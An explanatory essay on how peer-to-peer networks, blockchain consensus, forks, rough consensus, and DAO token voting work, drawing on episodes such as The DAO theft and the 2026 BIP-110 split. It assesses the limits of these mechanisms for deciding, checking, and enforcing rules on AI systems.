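# Peer-to-peer networks and blockchains for community decisions, and their limits for governing AI

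## What peer-to-peer networks and blockchains can and cannot guarantee

In a peer-to-peer network, computers exchange data directly, without a central server. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many such computers, which follow a common rule for agreeing on what to add next. Bitcoin, a payment system described in 2008 by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, was the first blockchain to work at scale. Ethereum, launched in 2015, extended the idea from payments to programs. Groups of strangers have since used blockchains to hold common funds, count votes and carry out the results without appointing anyone to run the process. Some people now propose using the same tools to govern artificial intelligence. How well they could do that depends on what they guarantee, which is less than newcomers tend to assume.

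### Passing messages without a server

A computer that joins a peer-to-peer network first has to find the others. *Networking layer*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation, describes how this works. The software comes with the addresses of a few "bootnodes", machines used only to help new computers, or nodes, find others. The new node sends a bootnode a short message, receives a matching reply, and asks for a list of neighbours, which are nodes with similar ID numbers, wherever they are located. It then exchanges the same short messages with each neighbour and no longer needs the bootnode. The people who write the software choose the bootnode list, so a little central control remains.

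After that, messages spread by gossip. Each node passes a new message to its peers, they pass it to theirs, and soon most of the network has a copy. Some nodes can miss a message, but a Bitcoin node that misses a block of transactions will detect the gap when the next block arrives and request the missing one.

Gossip cannot settle the order of events. Suppose someone sends the same coin to two people at once. Half the computers in the network receive one payment first, and half receive the other. Each recipient can check that the signature is genuine but can't tell from it whether the coin was already spent. A bank solves this by seeing every payment and deciding which came first. Nakamoto writes in *Bitcoin* that, without a bank, participants must announce every transaction publicly and agree on a single history.

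### Fake identities and costly votes

If anyone may join a network, a vote among its computers is an unreliable way to agree on a history, because one machine can pose as thousands. Douceur named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and showed how hard it is to stop. The network can make each newcomer prove that it has some resource, for instance by solving a computational puzzle, but an attacker with fifty times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still present fifty identities. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same hardware to create unlimited identities. Accepted members could instead vouch for new ones, but enough fake members could vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and test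 one another simultaneously, conditions he thought no large system could meet.

Bitcoin works within that result by counting computing power instead of participants. Nakamoto rejected one vote per internet address, because anyone able to obtain many addresses could subvert it, and proposed "essentially one-CPU-one-vote" instead. An attacker who splits one computer into a thousand identities therefore gains nothing. But influence then depends on how much computing power a participant can afford, so a system meant to give each person one vote needs a further defence, such as proof of personhood.

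The method, called proof of work, relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Each competing node gathers transactions into a block, adds the hash of the previous block, and tries one filler value after another until the hash of the whole block begins with a required number of zeros. Finding such a value takes a huge number of attempts, but checking it takes a single calculation. The first node to succeed broadcasts its block and collects new coins and fees. The other nodes check that the transactions are valid and the coins unspent, then start work on the next block. If two nodes succeed at almost the same moment, the chain splits into two branches until one grows longer, and every node switches to that one.

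Because each block contains the hash of the one before, an attacker who wants to change an old entry must redo that block and every later one, and then overtake the honest nodes. Let *p* be the chance that an honest node finds the next block and *q* the chance that the attacker does. The attacker's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z* if *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. Nakamoto also allowed for blocks the attacker might prepare in secret, and calculated how many blocks a recipient should wait for to keep the risk of a reversed payment below 0.1 per cent. The recipient should wait for five blocks if the attacker has 10 per cent of the computing power, 24 if the attacker has 30 per cent, and 340 if the attacker has 45 per cent. At half or more, no wait is long enough. Even then, the attacker can only take back their own recent payments, because spending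 other people's coins would require the owners' signatures.

Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which participants commit money as a deposit, in September 2022. According to the documentation page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, validators, the participants who have a say in what enters the record, must each deposit 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. The protocol can destroy some or all of a validator's deposit if the validator cheats.

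### One transaction, from signature to settled record

On Ethereum, a vote cast on the blockchain itself, or "on-chain", is a transaction like any payment. The voter's wallet software signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the voter should hold, and attaches a fee. A node checks that the signature is valid and that the account can pay, adds the vote to its list of pending transactions, and passes it on to other nodes.

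Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots. In each slot, the protocol picks one validator pseudo-randomly to propose a block. That validator bundles pending transactions, executes them, and broadcasts the block with the results. Whoever builds the block has some freedom over which transactions to include and in what order, and specialised firms arrange the contents for profit. The other nodes execute all the transactions again and compare results, and a randomly chosen committee of validators signs votes for the block. Transactions usually get on the record this way within seconds, but at this point they can still be reversed.

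Finality takes longer, about 15 minutes. An epoch lasts 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes, and its first block serves as a checkpoint. When validators with at least two-thirds of all staked ether endorse a link from one checkpoint to the next, the earlier checkpoint and everything before it become final.

The two-thirds rule makes rewriting history expensive. Two conflicting records can both become final only if validators with two-thirds of the stake sign each one, so validators with at least one-third must have signed both. Their contradictory signatures prove they cheated, and the protocol confiscates part or all of their deposits, a penalty called slashing. A validator who cheats alone loses around 1 per cent of the deposit, but if many cheat at about the same time, they can lose everything. Validators with a third of the stake can also block finality by withholding their votes. If finality stalls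 for more than four epochs, the protocol starts draining their deposits until the other validators again hold two-thirds of the stake.

An attacker with a majority of the stake could still decide which version of recent events prevails. The network's automatic defences cannot prevent this. As a last resort, *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* describes how honest validators, exchanges and application developers could agree among themselves to ignore the attacker's version and continue with their own.

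### Programs, tokens, DAOs and oracles

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), likens a blockchain to a public bulletin board on which anyone can post and nobody can erase. If every node interprets the posts by the same fixed rules, the bulletin board works as a computer. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that the network runs exactly as written. For example, a smart contract could hold a club's savings and release them only when three of five named members have signed.

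A token is a transferable unit recorded on a blockchain, and a governance token carries voting rights. Holders of the governance token UNI, for example, can vote on decisions about Uniswap, an exchange that runs on smart contracts. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that governs shared funds or software through smart contracts and votes. UNI holders do this when they vote on spending from Uniswap's treasury.

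All of these deal with things already on the blockchain. An oracle is a service that supplies a blockchain with facts from outside it. For example, the insurer AXA's flight-delay product, Fizzy, needed one to supply flight status to the contract. This need is known as the oracle problem, because it brings back the trusted intermediary that the rest of the design was meant to remove. The common remedy is a committee of servers that fetch the same fact independently, with a rule for combining their answers. This works as long as the dishonest servers stay below some fraction, often a third.

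Even a perfect committee can establish only where data came from. If a contract pays out on rain in New York as reported by a particular website, the oracle can ensure that the report came from that website, but not that it rained. The source of private data is harder to establish because the encryption that protects web pages relies on a key that the site and the user share, so a user could forge a bank statement and nobody else could tell. Some newer oracles keep part of that key from the user, who can then prove that a bank lists their credit score as above 700 without revealing anything else, though the bank could still have the score wrong. The survey's acknowledgment of this limit is more persuasive because one of its editors, Ari Juels, is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, an oracle company.

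### How far the guarantees reach

A well-run blockchain keeps its record unaltered, runs its programs as written, and stays available even to people whom some validators want to shut out. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though other blockchains have had repeated ones. These guarantees hold only while attackers control less than the critical share of computing power or stake. Because the record is public, votes on it are public too unless the designers add further cryptography to keep them private.

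A blockchain offers, in the survey's words, "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". For example, some cameras now sign their pictures to show that a physical device took them, and some companies log those signatures on a blockchain. If someone uses such a camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a good monitor, the signature will be valid, and the blockchain will permanently preserve the misleading record.

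The network runs a badly drafted contract as reliably as a good one. Allen and colleagues observe that users regularly deploy contracts that do not match their intentions, sometimes with disastrous results. The protection that stops cheats from rewriting the rules also makes legitimate repairs harder.

A smart contract can only move the tokens it controls and slash deposits that people have already handed over. If a DAO votes to switch off a server, somebody with access to the server has to do it, and that person may refuse. Similarly, giving an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet does not stop whoever runs its machines from shutting it down, according to the survey, although promoters call such agents autonomous.

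### Why a large AI model cannot run inside a smart contract

Running the AI system on the blockchain itself could close part of the gap, because the network would run it exactly as written, but a blockchain has little computing power. Each node checks a proposed block by repeating every computation in it, so that it doesn't have to rely on the validator who proposed the block. Adding computers therefore adds repetitions but no speed, and the whole network can do only about as much work as one modest machine.

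Ethereum rations this capacity in units called gas. Users pay for the gas each operation uses, and each block has a gas limit. The limit rose to 60 million with the Fusaka upgrade (Blockworks, *Ethereum devs finalize Fusaka testnet rollout*). Developers have agreed on a limit of at least 200 million for the next upgrade, Glamsterdam (Beiko 2026, *Soldøgn Interop Recap*). Glamsterdam is still in testing and is due to be activated on a test network called Hoodi on 15 December 2026 (Chowdhary 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*).

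This is far from what AI requires, as a rough calculation shows. A language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) is small by current standards. To produce one word or fragment of a word, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Ethereum charges 5 gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so each word or fragment would use about 64 billion gas. At 60 million gas per block, that would fill more than a thousand blocks, which would take the entire network about three and a half hours. At 200 million, it would still take over an hour. Neither figure includes the gas for storing and reading the parameters.

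In *EIP-8025*, von Daniels (2026) proposed avoiding this repetition by having one machine execute a block and publish a short cryptographic proof that it did so correctly. Other nodes could check the proof instead of repeating the work, and checking takes about the same time whether a block contains 60 million gas or 600 million. The proposal was for the upgrade after Glamsterdam. The proofs would be optional at first, and ordinary re-execution would still decide which blocks are valid. Producing proofs for the largest AI models is still far too slow, so for now these models run off-chain, on ordinary servers, and the blockchain receives a result that someone else vouches for.

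### Four jobs in governing AI

A blockchain can count votes on a rule for AI very well and still provide no way to check whether anyone obeyed the rule. Governing AI involves four jobs, and a tool that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

- **Decide:** settle what the people who build and use an AI system may do with it.
- **Check:** find out what they actually did.
- **Enforce:** make the decision hold against someone who would rather ignore it.
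- **Act in time:** do all of this before the harm happens.

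## Decisions without a formal vote: rough consensus and network splits

Blockchain communities sometimes need to change the blockchain's rules, for instance to allow larger blocks. Nobody can order them to do it, because each node checks incoming blocks against the rules in its own software, and only the person who runs the node can replace that software. A new rule takes effect when enough people choose to install the new software.

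### From proposal to new rule

A change usually starts as a written proposal, which developers debate in public. If it survives the debate, someone writes a working version, and the maintainers of the main software may include it in a release. Node operators then decide whether to install that release. If some do and others refuse, the network can fork into two chains that share a history up to the split and have separate records after it.

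The risk of a split depends on the kind of change. A soft fork tightens the rules, so nodes running the old software still accept blocks made under the new ones. If most miners (the nodes that compete to add blocks) adopt the tighter rules, their chain grows fastest and the old nodes follow it without upgrading. If few miners do, the upgraded nodes reject the majority's blocks as invalid and end up on a separate, shorter chain. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbid, such as a bigger block. Old nodes reject such blocks no matter how much computing power the upgraded miners have, so the network splits unless everyone upgrades.

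### Rough consensus at the IETF

Much of this culture comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its motto comes from a 1992 talk in which Dave Clark rejected kings, presidents and voting in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Resnick (2014) wrote *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* to explain the practice because he thought participants were drifting back towards majority rule.

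The IETF could hardly hold a vote, because it has no members, only participants. Instead, the chair of a working group looks for objections. Asking whether everyone is happy with option A only brings complaints, so Resnick recommends asking whether anyone cannot live with it, and why. The group must then fix each problem or explain why it isn't worth fixing. Once the group has done so honestly, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy, though the objector can appeal. An objection remains unanswered if the objector gives up from exhaustion, or if two factions agree to ignore the flaws in each other's proposals.

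A hundred people in favour and five against may therefore fall short of rough consensus. If the five warn that a protocol will clog the network and nobody replies, the chair has to wait for an answer. Resnick also describes the reverse case, where an engineer loses an argument and recruits a hundred colleagues to post in support. If the chair asks each of them for a reason and none replies, the chair may still decide in favour of the handful who won the argument. Asking for reasons gives some protection against the fake identities that Douceur described, since a hundred invented participants add nothing unless one of them has a new argument.

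At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option instead of raising their hands, so that nobody mistakes the result for a count. The chair uses the hum to decide where to start the discussion.

The method relies on the chair's judgement about which objections matter. Resnick admits that the case of the hundred recruits would be very hard to judge, and harder still to review on appeal. The method also works better for engineers who agree on what counts as a failure than for factions who disagree about what the system is for.

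### Improvement proposals in Bitcoin and Ethereum

Murch (2025) writes in *Updated BIP Process* that "no formal or informal decision body governs Bitcoin development". The document sets out the current procedure for Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, or BIPs. An author raises an idea on the developers' mailing list and then submits a draft. Editors give the draft a number if it is on topic, properly formatted and of interest to others, but the number does not imply approval. The author marks the proposal "Complete" once it is ready for adoption, with working software and tests where they apply. It becomes "Deployed" when there is evidence that people use it, and "Closed" when they don't.

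Murch defined rough consensus on changes to the procedure itself as at least a month of open discussion, with real engagement and no substantiated objection left unaddressed. Murch's own proposal had to go through a similar process. Murch listed its supporters and the concerns that revisions had dealt with, but a participant said that authors should not judge consensus on their own proposals. Others then said that they perceived rough consensus. On 14 January 2026, Murch announced in *Follow-up regarding Motion to Activate BIP 3* that the new procedure was in force, a year after the proposal got its number.

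Soft forks also require miners to signal that they are ready by setting a marker in the blocks they produce. The new rule locks in once enough blocks in a 2,016-block period (about two weeks) carry the marker. The standard threshold is 95 per cent. Taproot, an upgrade to Bitcoin's signatures and scripts, won broad support from miners and took effect in November 2021 without leaving a lasting minority chain, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026).

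Ethereum has a similar system of written proposals but uses hard forks routinely. Several independent teams write its node software. Their developers meet on regular public calls, choose which Ethereum Improvement Proposals to bundle into the next upgrade, and try the bundle on test networks before they set a date. Validators who don't upgrade by that date stay on the old chain, so nearly all validators upgrade.

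### The block-size dispute

In 2010 Nakamoto limited Bitcoin's blocks to one megabyte, enough for only a few transactions a second. As traffic grew, one camp wanted bigger blocks to keep payments cheap. The other feared that bigger blocks would make nodes too expensive for ordinary people to run and leave the checking to a few companies. Many in this second camp preferred Segregated Witness (SegWit), a soft fork that made room for more transactions by counting signatures less heavily towards the limit.

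Miners could signal for SegWit from November 2016, but for months support stayed far below the 95 per cent needed to activate it. In May 2017, 58 companies, including miners with over 80 per cent of the computing power, agreed in New York to adopt SegWit first and double the block size later. Some node operators announced that from 1 August they would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit. Miners complied in July. On 1 August some supporters of bigger blocks left anyway and started Bitcoin Cash, which allowed blocks of up to eight megabytes. Anyone who owned bitcoin at the split then had the same number of coins on both chains. SegWit took effect on the main chain on 24 August.

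On 8 November the organisers of the New York agreement called off its second half, the hard fork to larger blocks, because they had not built enough consensus. Most of the mining power and many of the biggest businesses had been unable to push the fork past the objections of developers and users. It is harder to say whether the node operators' ultimatum or the companies' agreement gave SegWit its majority, because both pushed miners to support it.

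### The theft from The DAO

Ethereum's most famous fork reversed a theft. The DAO, an early decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund run by smart contracts. It opened in April 2016 and within weeks raised ether worth more than $150 million from over 11,000 investors. Its code paid out money before it updated the recipient's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this by repeatedly requesting the same withdrawal before the balance changed. The attacker moved 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million and nearly a third of the fund, into a separate account. Developers had already proposed fixes, which were awaiting the members' approval.

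The contract's rules held the ether in that account for 28 days, which gave people time to argue. Some said that the attacker had done only what the code allowed, and that reversing the transfer would defeat the purpose of a record that nobody can alter. Others saw no reason for thousands of investors to pay for a programming error. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87 per cent favoured reversal, though holders of only about 5 per cent of all ether took part.

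On 20 July a hard fork moved the money to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the fork, but a minority kept the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. So a blockchain's history is permanent only while most of its users want it to be. The repair took 33 days, and without the delay built into The DAO's code, the attacker could have sold the ether long before then.

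### The dispute over stored data

Since 2022, people have stored images and other files in Bitcoin transactions. Ohm (2025), in *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork*, proposed making most pieces of data longer than 256 bytes invalid for about a year. Ohm's central argument was that a miner collects one fee for including a file, while every node operator has to download it and store it indefinitely without payment. Ohm answered the objection that banning one use invites bans on others by saying that the rules would expire and leave payments alone. Ohm conceded that people could still split files up and disguise them, and that in rare cases the rules might freeze someone's coins.

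The proposal, BIP-110, needed signals from only 55 per cent of blocks, on the grounds that the matter was urgent. It also included an ultimatum like the one in 2017, under which nodes running the new rules would reject any block from 961,632 onward that did not signal support. In July, orangesurf (2026) warned that without miners, those nodes would strand themselves on a minority chain.

BIP-110 also had little support among traders. In 2026 the only working prediction market on it attracted 4.6 bitcoin in total, and traders there mostly priced its chances at below 20 per cent. Before the 2017 split, by contrast, traders had bought and sold contracts on the future value of each side's coins. According to Jameson Lopp of the custody company Casa, this trading showed miners and exchanges that people were backing bigger blocks with real money.

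The network split on 8 August 2026. According to the timeline in b10c's *BIP-110 monitoring stream*, the two sides' last shared block arrived at 19:33 UTC. Three minutes later a miner found a block without the signal, and the enforcing nodes rejected it. BIP-110's supporters found a block of their own at 20:12 and a second soon after, but then their chain stalled. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, so the new chain kept the whole network's difficulty, but it had only about 0.15 per cent of the network's computing power. Those blocks, normally two weeks' worth, would have taken some 25 years. COIN360 noted that miners had little reason to help because they would have done the same work for a coin with no established market.

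The next day, Atack (2026) proposed in *BIP 110* to mark the BIP as closed. A supporter objected that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing it. Murch answered that the supporters' chain had gained two blocks while the main chain had gained 134. The node count is weak evidence, since one person can run many nodes. The editors closed the BIP on 10 August. The supporters' chain had gained a third block by 12 August, according to the developers' thread *Brainstorming* (2026).

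The minority later made a hard fork of its own. Luke Dashjr's *Draft BIP* documents its switch to a mining algorithm that existing Bitcoin mining machines cannot run. Dashjr, who wrote the original draft of BIP-110, maintains that the minority chain is the real Bitcoin and that the miners who ignored its rules created an altcoin, which he calls "Spamcoin". The data limits never took effect on the chain that nearly everyone else calls Bitcoin.

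### Who holds informal power

Dashjr was also one of the six editors of the BIP repository. The others removed him about 26 hours after Murch filed a motion accusing him of favouring his own proposal (The Defiant, *Bitcoin's BIP Editors Remove Luke Dashjr Two Days After BIP-110 Fork Stalled*). Dashjr called the accusations false. In *Motion to remove Luke Dashjr from BIP Editors*, Lopp (2026) called the motion unprecedented because there was no written procedure for removing an editor, though he thought the others had no duty to keep working with Dashjr. Another developer, Antoine Riard, supported the removal but wanted Dashjr to have at least two weeks to answer.

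How much this matters depends on how much power editors have. In *BIP 110*, a discussion jonatack (2026) opened about closing the proposal, the veteran developer Gregory Maxwell insisted that the "BIPs repo is emphatically not the governance of bitcoin" and warned that treating editors as an authority would turn them into one. The fork partly supports Maxwell, since changing the proposal's label could not have produced more blocks. But editors and maintainers do influence what people notice and install. Dashjr also maintains Bitcoin Knots, the software that shipped BIP-110's rules, and Maxwell noted that many supporters said they hadn't known it would split the chain.

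Miners decide which chain keeps growing, though many leave the choice to the operator of a pool, a service that combines their computing power. In the last period before the split, 51 of 2,016 blocks signalled for BIP-110, all of them from Ocean, a pool that Dashjr chaired. Ocean later promised to refund about 0.3 bitcoin to miners whose machines it had directed to the breakaway chain for about 18 hours, according to The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits*.

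Exchanges and other large businesses decide which coins people can easily sell. Ethereum Classic gained a market within days of the 2016 fork because the exchange Poloniex listed it. When Ethereum moved to proof of stake in 2022, the companies behind the two largest dollar-backed tokens announced that they would support only the new chain, which left copies of those tokens on any rival chain worthless. A company that declares itself neutral can still favour one side. Ripple (2026) declared a "strictly neutral position" on BIP-110 for its custody service, which stores coins for institutions, but said it would follow the majority chain and told customers who ran their own equipment to make sure their nodes would not enforce the new rules.

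None of these groups can impose a change alone, as the New York companies discovered. Blocking a change is much easier, so the existing rules usually survive, whether or not they are good.

### Leaving as a safeguard, and its limit

Forks give minorities an option that citizens and shareholders rarely have. The software is open and the ledger is public, so dissenters can copy both and continue under the rules they prefer, with their balances intact. Ethereum's majority couldn't make anyone use the chain on which it took back the stolen ether. The threat of departure also restrains whoever has influence, since a community that overrides a large minority may lose its users and much of the value of its coins. In a voluntary group whose decisions affect only its members, the ability to fork protects minorities strongly without any vote.

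Dissenters who leave a network, however, cannot copy the miners, the exchanges or the dollars behind a token. Small chains are also easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained a majority of Ethereum Classic's computing power and rewrote parts of its recent history. One of Dashjr's reasons for changing the mining algorithm was that he feared a similar attack.

Network splits have a more serious limitation for governing AI, because leaving protects people only from rules that bind members. Someone who opposed the reversal of The DAO theft could avoid it by using Ethereum Classic, and someone who objects to storing strangers' images can stop running a Bitcoin node. But if a community votes to release an AI model capable of breaking into hospital computers, a member who votes against the release and leaves is no safer than before, and neither are the patients, who were never members.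 If the community votes to restrict the model, a reckless minority can copy it and remove the restrictions. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with decentralised networks, and a fork would not stop such an agent.

Supporters of decentralised governance can fairly point out that AI companies also expose outsiders to risks they never accepted, but a court can order a company to stop even if its directors disagree. The law can also reach individual members of a forked community if the authorities can find them, but that protection comes from the state, not from the right to leave.

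## Token voting, delegation and who holds the power

Most disagreements don't justify splitting a network. Every few weeks a DAO has to decide whether to pay a contractor or change a fee, and its members usually settle such questions by voting with their tokens. Each token normally carries one vote, so someone with a thousand tokens has a thousand votes. This works like a shareholder vote, except that software counts the votes and often carries out the result.

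### One proposal from draft to execution

A member of Uniswap's DAO who wants to pay a security firm from the treasury, for example, first posts a draft on the DAO's forum, where anyone can criticise it. Most ideas go no further. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, counted 894 proposal threads on the forum up to July 2025, but only 87 proposals had reached a binding on-chain vote by that June, and 59 had been executed. Many threads were never meant to end in a vote, but moderators and well-known members clearly have influence at this stage that token counts don't measure.

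If the draft survives, a five-day poll called a temperature check shows whether it has enough support to continue. To then submit it on-chain, the author needs the backing of 1 million UNI, or 0.1 per cent of the billion in existence, according to Uniswap's *Governance Process*. A small holder has to persuade someone with that much voting power to submit it. The threshold keeps out spam, but it also means that at most a few hundred people can put a question to the vote.

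The proposal includes the exact code that will run if it passes. Most voters can't read that code, so they rely on others to check that it matches the description.

Voting opens after a two-day wait. The contract then takes a snapshot of balances, and only votes held at that moment count. Anyone who buys tokens later has to wait for the next proposal, and nobody can vote, move their tokens to a second account and vote again. Members have seven days to vote for or against, or to abstain.

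To pass, the proposal needs more votes for than against, and it must reach a quorum, the minimum voting power required for a decision to count. Uniswap sets its quorum at 40 million UNI and counts only votes in favour towards it. Where votes against also count, opponents may do better not to vote, since their votes could help the proposal reach the quorum.

A large holder could also wait until the last minute and push a neglected proposal over the quorum before others can react. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes widely used governance software, offers an optional module that guards against this by keeping voting open for a minimum period after a proposal reaches its quorum.

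A successful proposal enters a timelock, a compulsory delay before execution, which lasts two days at Uniswap. After that, anyone can trigger the code that pays the security firm. In OpenZeppelin's standard design, the timelock contract holds the treasury, so there is no treasurer who could refuse to pay. The process takes at least 11 days from submission, or 16 with the temperature check.

### Votes that someone else has to carry out

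Many DAOs vote on a website called Snapshot, which uses a snapshot of token balances. Voters sign a message with their private keys instead of sending a transaction, so they pay no fee. Snapshot adds up the signed messages off-chain and publishes the result, but nothing on the blockchain changes when the vote closes. These DAOs usually keep their treasury in a multisignature wallet, which releases money only when enough named people sign, for example five of nine. Those people are expected to do what the vote decided.

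Free voting helps small holders, who might otherwise pay more in fees than their votes are worth to them. Human signers can also refuse to carry out an obvious fraud, but if they refuse to carry out an honest decision, the voters have no technical way to make them comply.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the councils of two DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO. Each DAO uses an off-chain vote to elect a seven-member council for a six-month term. The outgoing members must then remove themselves from the wallet and add their successors. Arbitrum and Synthetix hold their elections on-chain, and a smart contract makes the change whether or not the outgoing members agree.

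### Security councils

A timelock gives people time to notice a bad proposal but doesn't block it. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), a review of DAO design, points out that the delay is useful mainly when somebody has the authority to act before it runs out. Many DAOs give that authority to a security council, a small group whose members hold keys that can pause contracts, cancel queued proposals or speed up an urgent repair.

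Two incidents show why a service run by token voting might also give some people emergency powers. In September 2021, members of Compound, a lending service, approved an upgrade with a mistake in it, and the code began giving tokens to users who should not have received them. The repair had to go through the same slow voting process as the upgrade, and no vote could reverse the payments already made. In November 2023, Aave, another lending service, learned of a vulnerability in its code. People with emergency powers paused the affected markets, and token holders voted on the recovery afterwards. Madhwal and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to judge how often emergency powers work or are abused.

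A council's power depends on whether it can only pause activity or can also replace the code, whether its interventions expire, and whether token holders can dismiss its members. Voters rarely look at these details. A council that can only suspend one market for a week is a small exception to token voting, but one that can rewrite any contract without notice has more power than the token holders.

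Speed is the reason to accept that risk. An ordinary vote at Uniswap would take at least 11 days to stop a harmful use of an AI model, so any DAO that had to act faster would need something like a council.

### Delegation, and the tokens that never vote

Reading proposals takes hours, and a holder with a few hundred tokens has almost no chance of changing a result. Delegation lets such holders assign their votes to a delegate, who reads the proposals and votes for them. The delegate cannot sell the tokens, and the holder can take the votes back at any time. Most DAOs make holders assign all their votes to a single delegate.

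At Uniswap, a token has no vote until its owner delegates it. Owners who want to cast their own votes must delegate to their own address. In the delegation records that Messias and Ide mapped, 92 per cent of Uniswap's delegations were by accounts to themselves. The figure for Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which runs a system of readable names for blockchain addresses, was 29 per cent.

Delegating to oneself is a form of voter registration, and most tokens never get that far. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, using balances from 1 September 2025. In 36 of them, holders have to register somehow before they can vote. On average, only 21 per cent of the outstanding tokens in those 36 were registered. (Outstanding tokens exclude those in the DAO's own treasury and those that staff or investors have yet to earn.)

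Indifference explains only part of this. On average, centralised exchanges such as Coinbase held more than 10 per cent of outstanding tokens, and trading and lending contracts held another 3.5 per cent. Many of these contracts have no function for registering to vote. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, the exchanges and contracts held more tokens than all registered voters combined.

Letting exchanges vote with their customers' tokens would be easy but might make matters worse. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, then withdrew after a public outcry and called the registration a mistake. The staking service Lido requires no registration, and Pahari and colleagues calculate that Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote there. They would prefer exchanges to pass votes on to customers in proportion to their holdings, as some stockbrokers now do. That would require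 DAOs to let one account split its votes among many delegates.

Some DAOs go further than registration and require staking, so voters must lock up their tokens for a time. This is meant to keep out people who would buy votes, use them to do damage and then sell. None of the staking DAOs in the study had suffered such an attack. Some of these DAOs give the most votes and the largest share of profits to people who lock up their tokens for longest. At the exchange Curve, the longest period is four years.

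The four-year lock-up was meant to give power to committed owners, but few people want to give up access to their money for that long. Intermediaries, which are companies or smart contracts, therefore offer to lock up the tokens for people who want the income without the commitment. The customer gets a substitute token that earns most of the profits and can be sold at any time, and the intermediary keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve and 46 per cent in another DAO, Frax. Another intermediary, Aura, has 65 per cent in Balancer.

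Delegation itself does modest damage by comparison. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest delegates in each DAO with the ten largest direct voters. The delegates' share of the vote was more than five percentage points higher in a fifth of the DAOs, and 19.5 points higher at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. But delegation made hardly any difference in about 40 per cent of the DAOs that allow it. Much of the inequality comes from who owns the tokens, since the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs.

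### Two ways to measure concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists devised to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squared shares. If the delegates hold shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on of all delegated votes, then

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is 1 when one delegate holds all the voting power and 1/*n* when *n* delegates hold equal shares. An index of 0.25 therefore means voting power is as concentrated as it would be among four delegates with equal shares.

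The governance Nakamoto coefficient is easier to picture. It is the smallest number of delegates who together hold more than half the votes.

In a hypothetical DAO with 30 million delegated tokens and a quorum of 4 million votes in favour, the largest delegate holds 42 per cent. That is 12.6 million votes, more than three times the quorum. The next four delegates hold 15, 10, 8 and 5 per cent, and twenty small ones hold 1 per cent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares, is 0.22. The Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together hold a majority, is 2, because the top two hold 57 per cent. If the same 25 delegates had equal shares, the index would be 0.04 and the coefficient 13, and at least four delegates would have to vote in favour to meet the quorum.

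The largest delegate in this example can still lose if the others cast 12.6 million votes against a proposal it supports. But that is 72 per cent of their combined 17.4 million votes, and most delegates ignore most proposals.

### How concentrated DAOs are

The 42 per cent in the example is close to the real median. Madhwal and colleagues started with all 7,864 organisations listed on Tally, a website where DAO members delegate and vote. They removed tests, duplicates, organisations that had never held a vote, and those whose tokens they could not match to a market price, which left 54. Delegate records, collected on 5 October 2026, were available for 52 of these.

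| Measure | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegated votes | 41.6% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Five largest delegates' share | 88.7% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 97.8% | 39.3% | 100% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Governance Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Largest delegates needed to meet the quorum | 1 | 1 | 18 |

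The last row covers the 38 DAOs where delegates had enough votes to reach a valid quorum. In 24 of them, or 63 per cent, the largest delegate could do so alone, so the quorum did not guarantee the broad support it is meant to. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until more holders took part.

Turnout was also low. In the median DAO, the votes cast on recent proposals came to 4.3 per cent of all tokens, and the number of addresses voting was about 3 per cent of the number of registered delegates.

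Madhwal and colleagues caution that a delegate who could meet a quorum alone hasn't necessarily done so, let alone conspired with anyone, and that a proposal may need at least a majority as well as a quorum. The data also count addresses rather than people, so if one person controls several large addresses, real concentration is even higher than the table suggests.

Inactive DAOs don't explain this result. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs in the sample had completed a vote in the previous year, and a neglected DAO could easily end up with one delegate who never left. But among the active DAOs with a valid quorum, the largest delegate could meet it alone in 14 of 23, almost the same proportion. The sample leaves out DAOs that vote only on Snapshot, so it provides little evidence about them.

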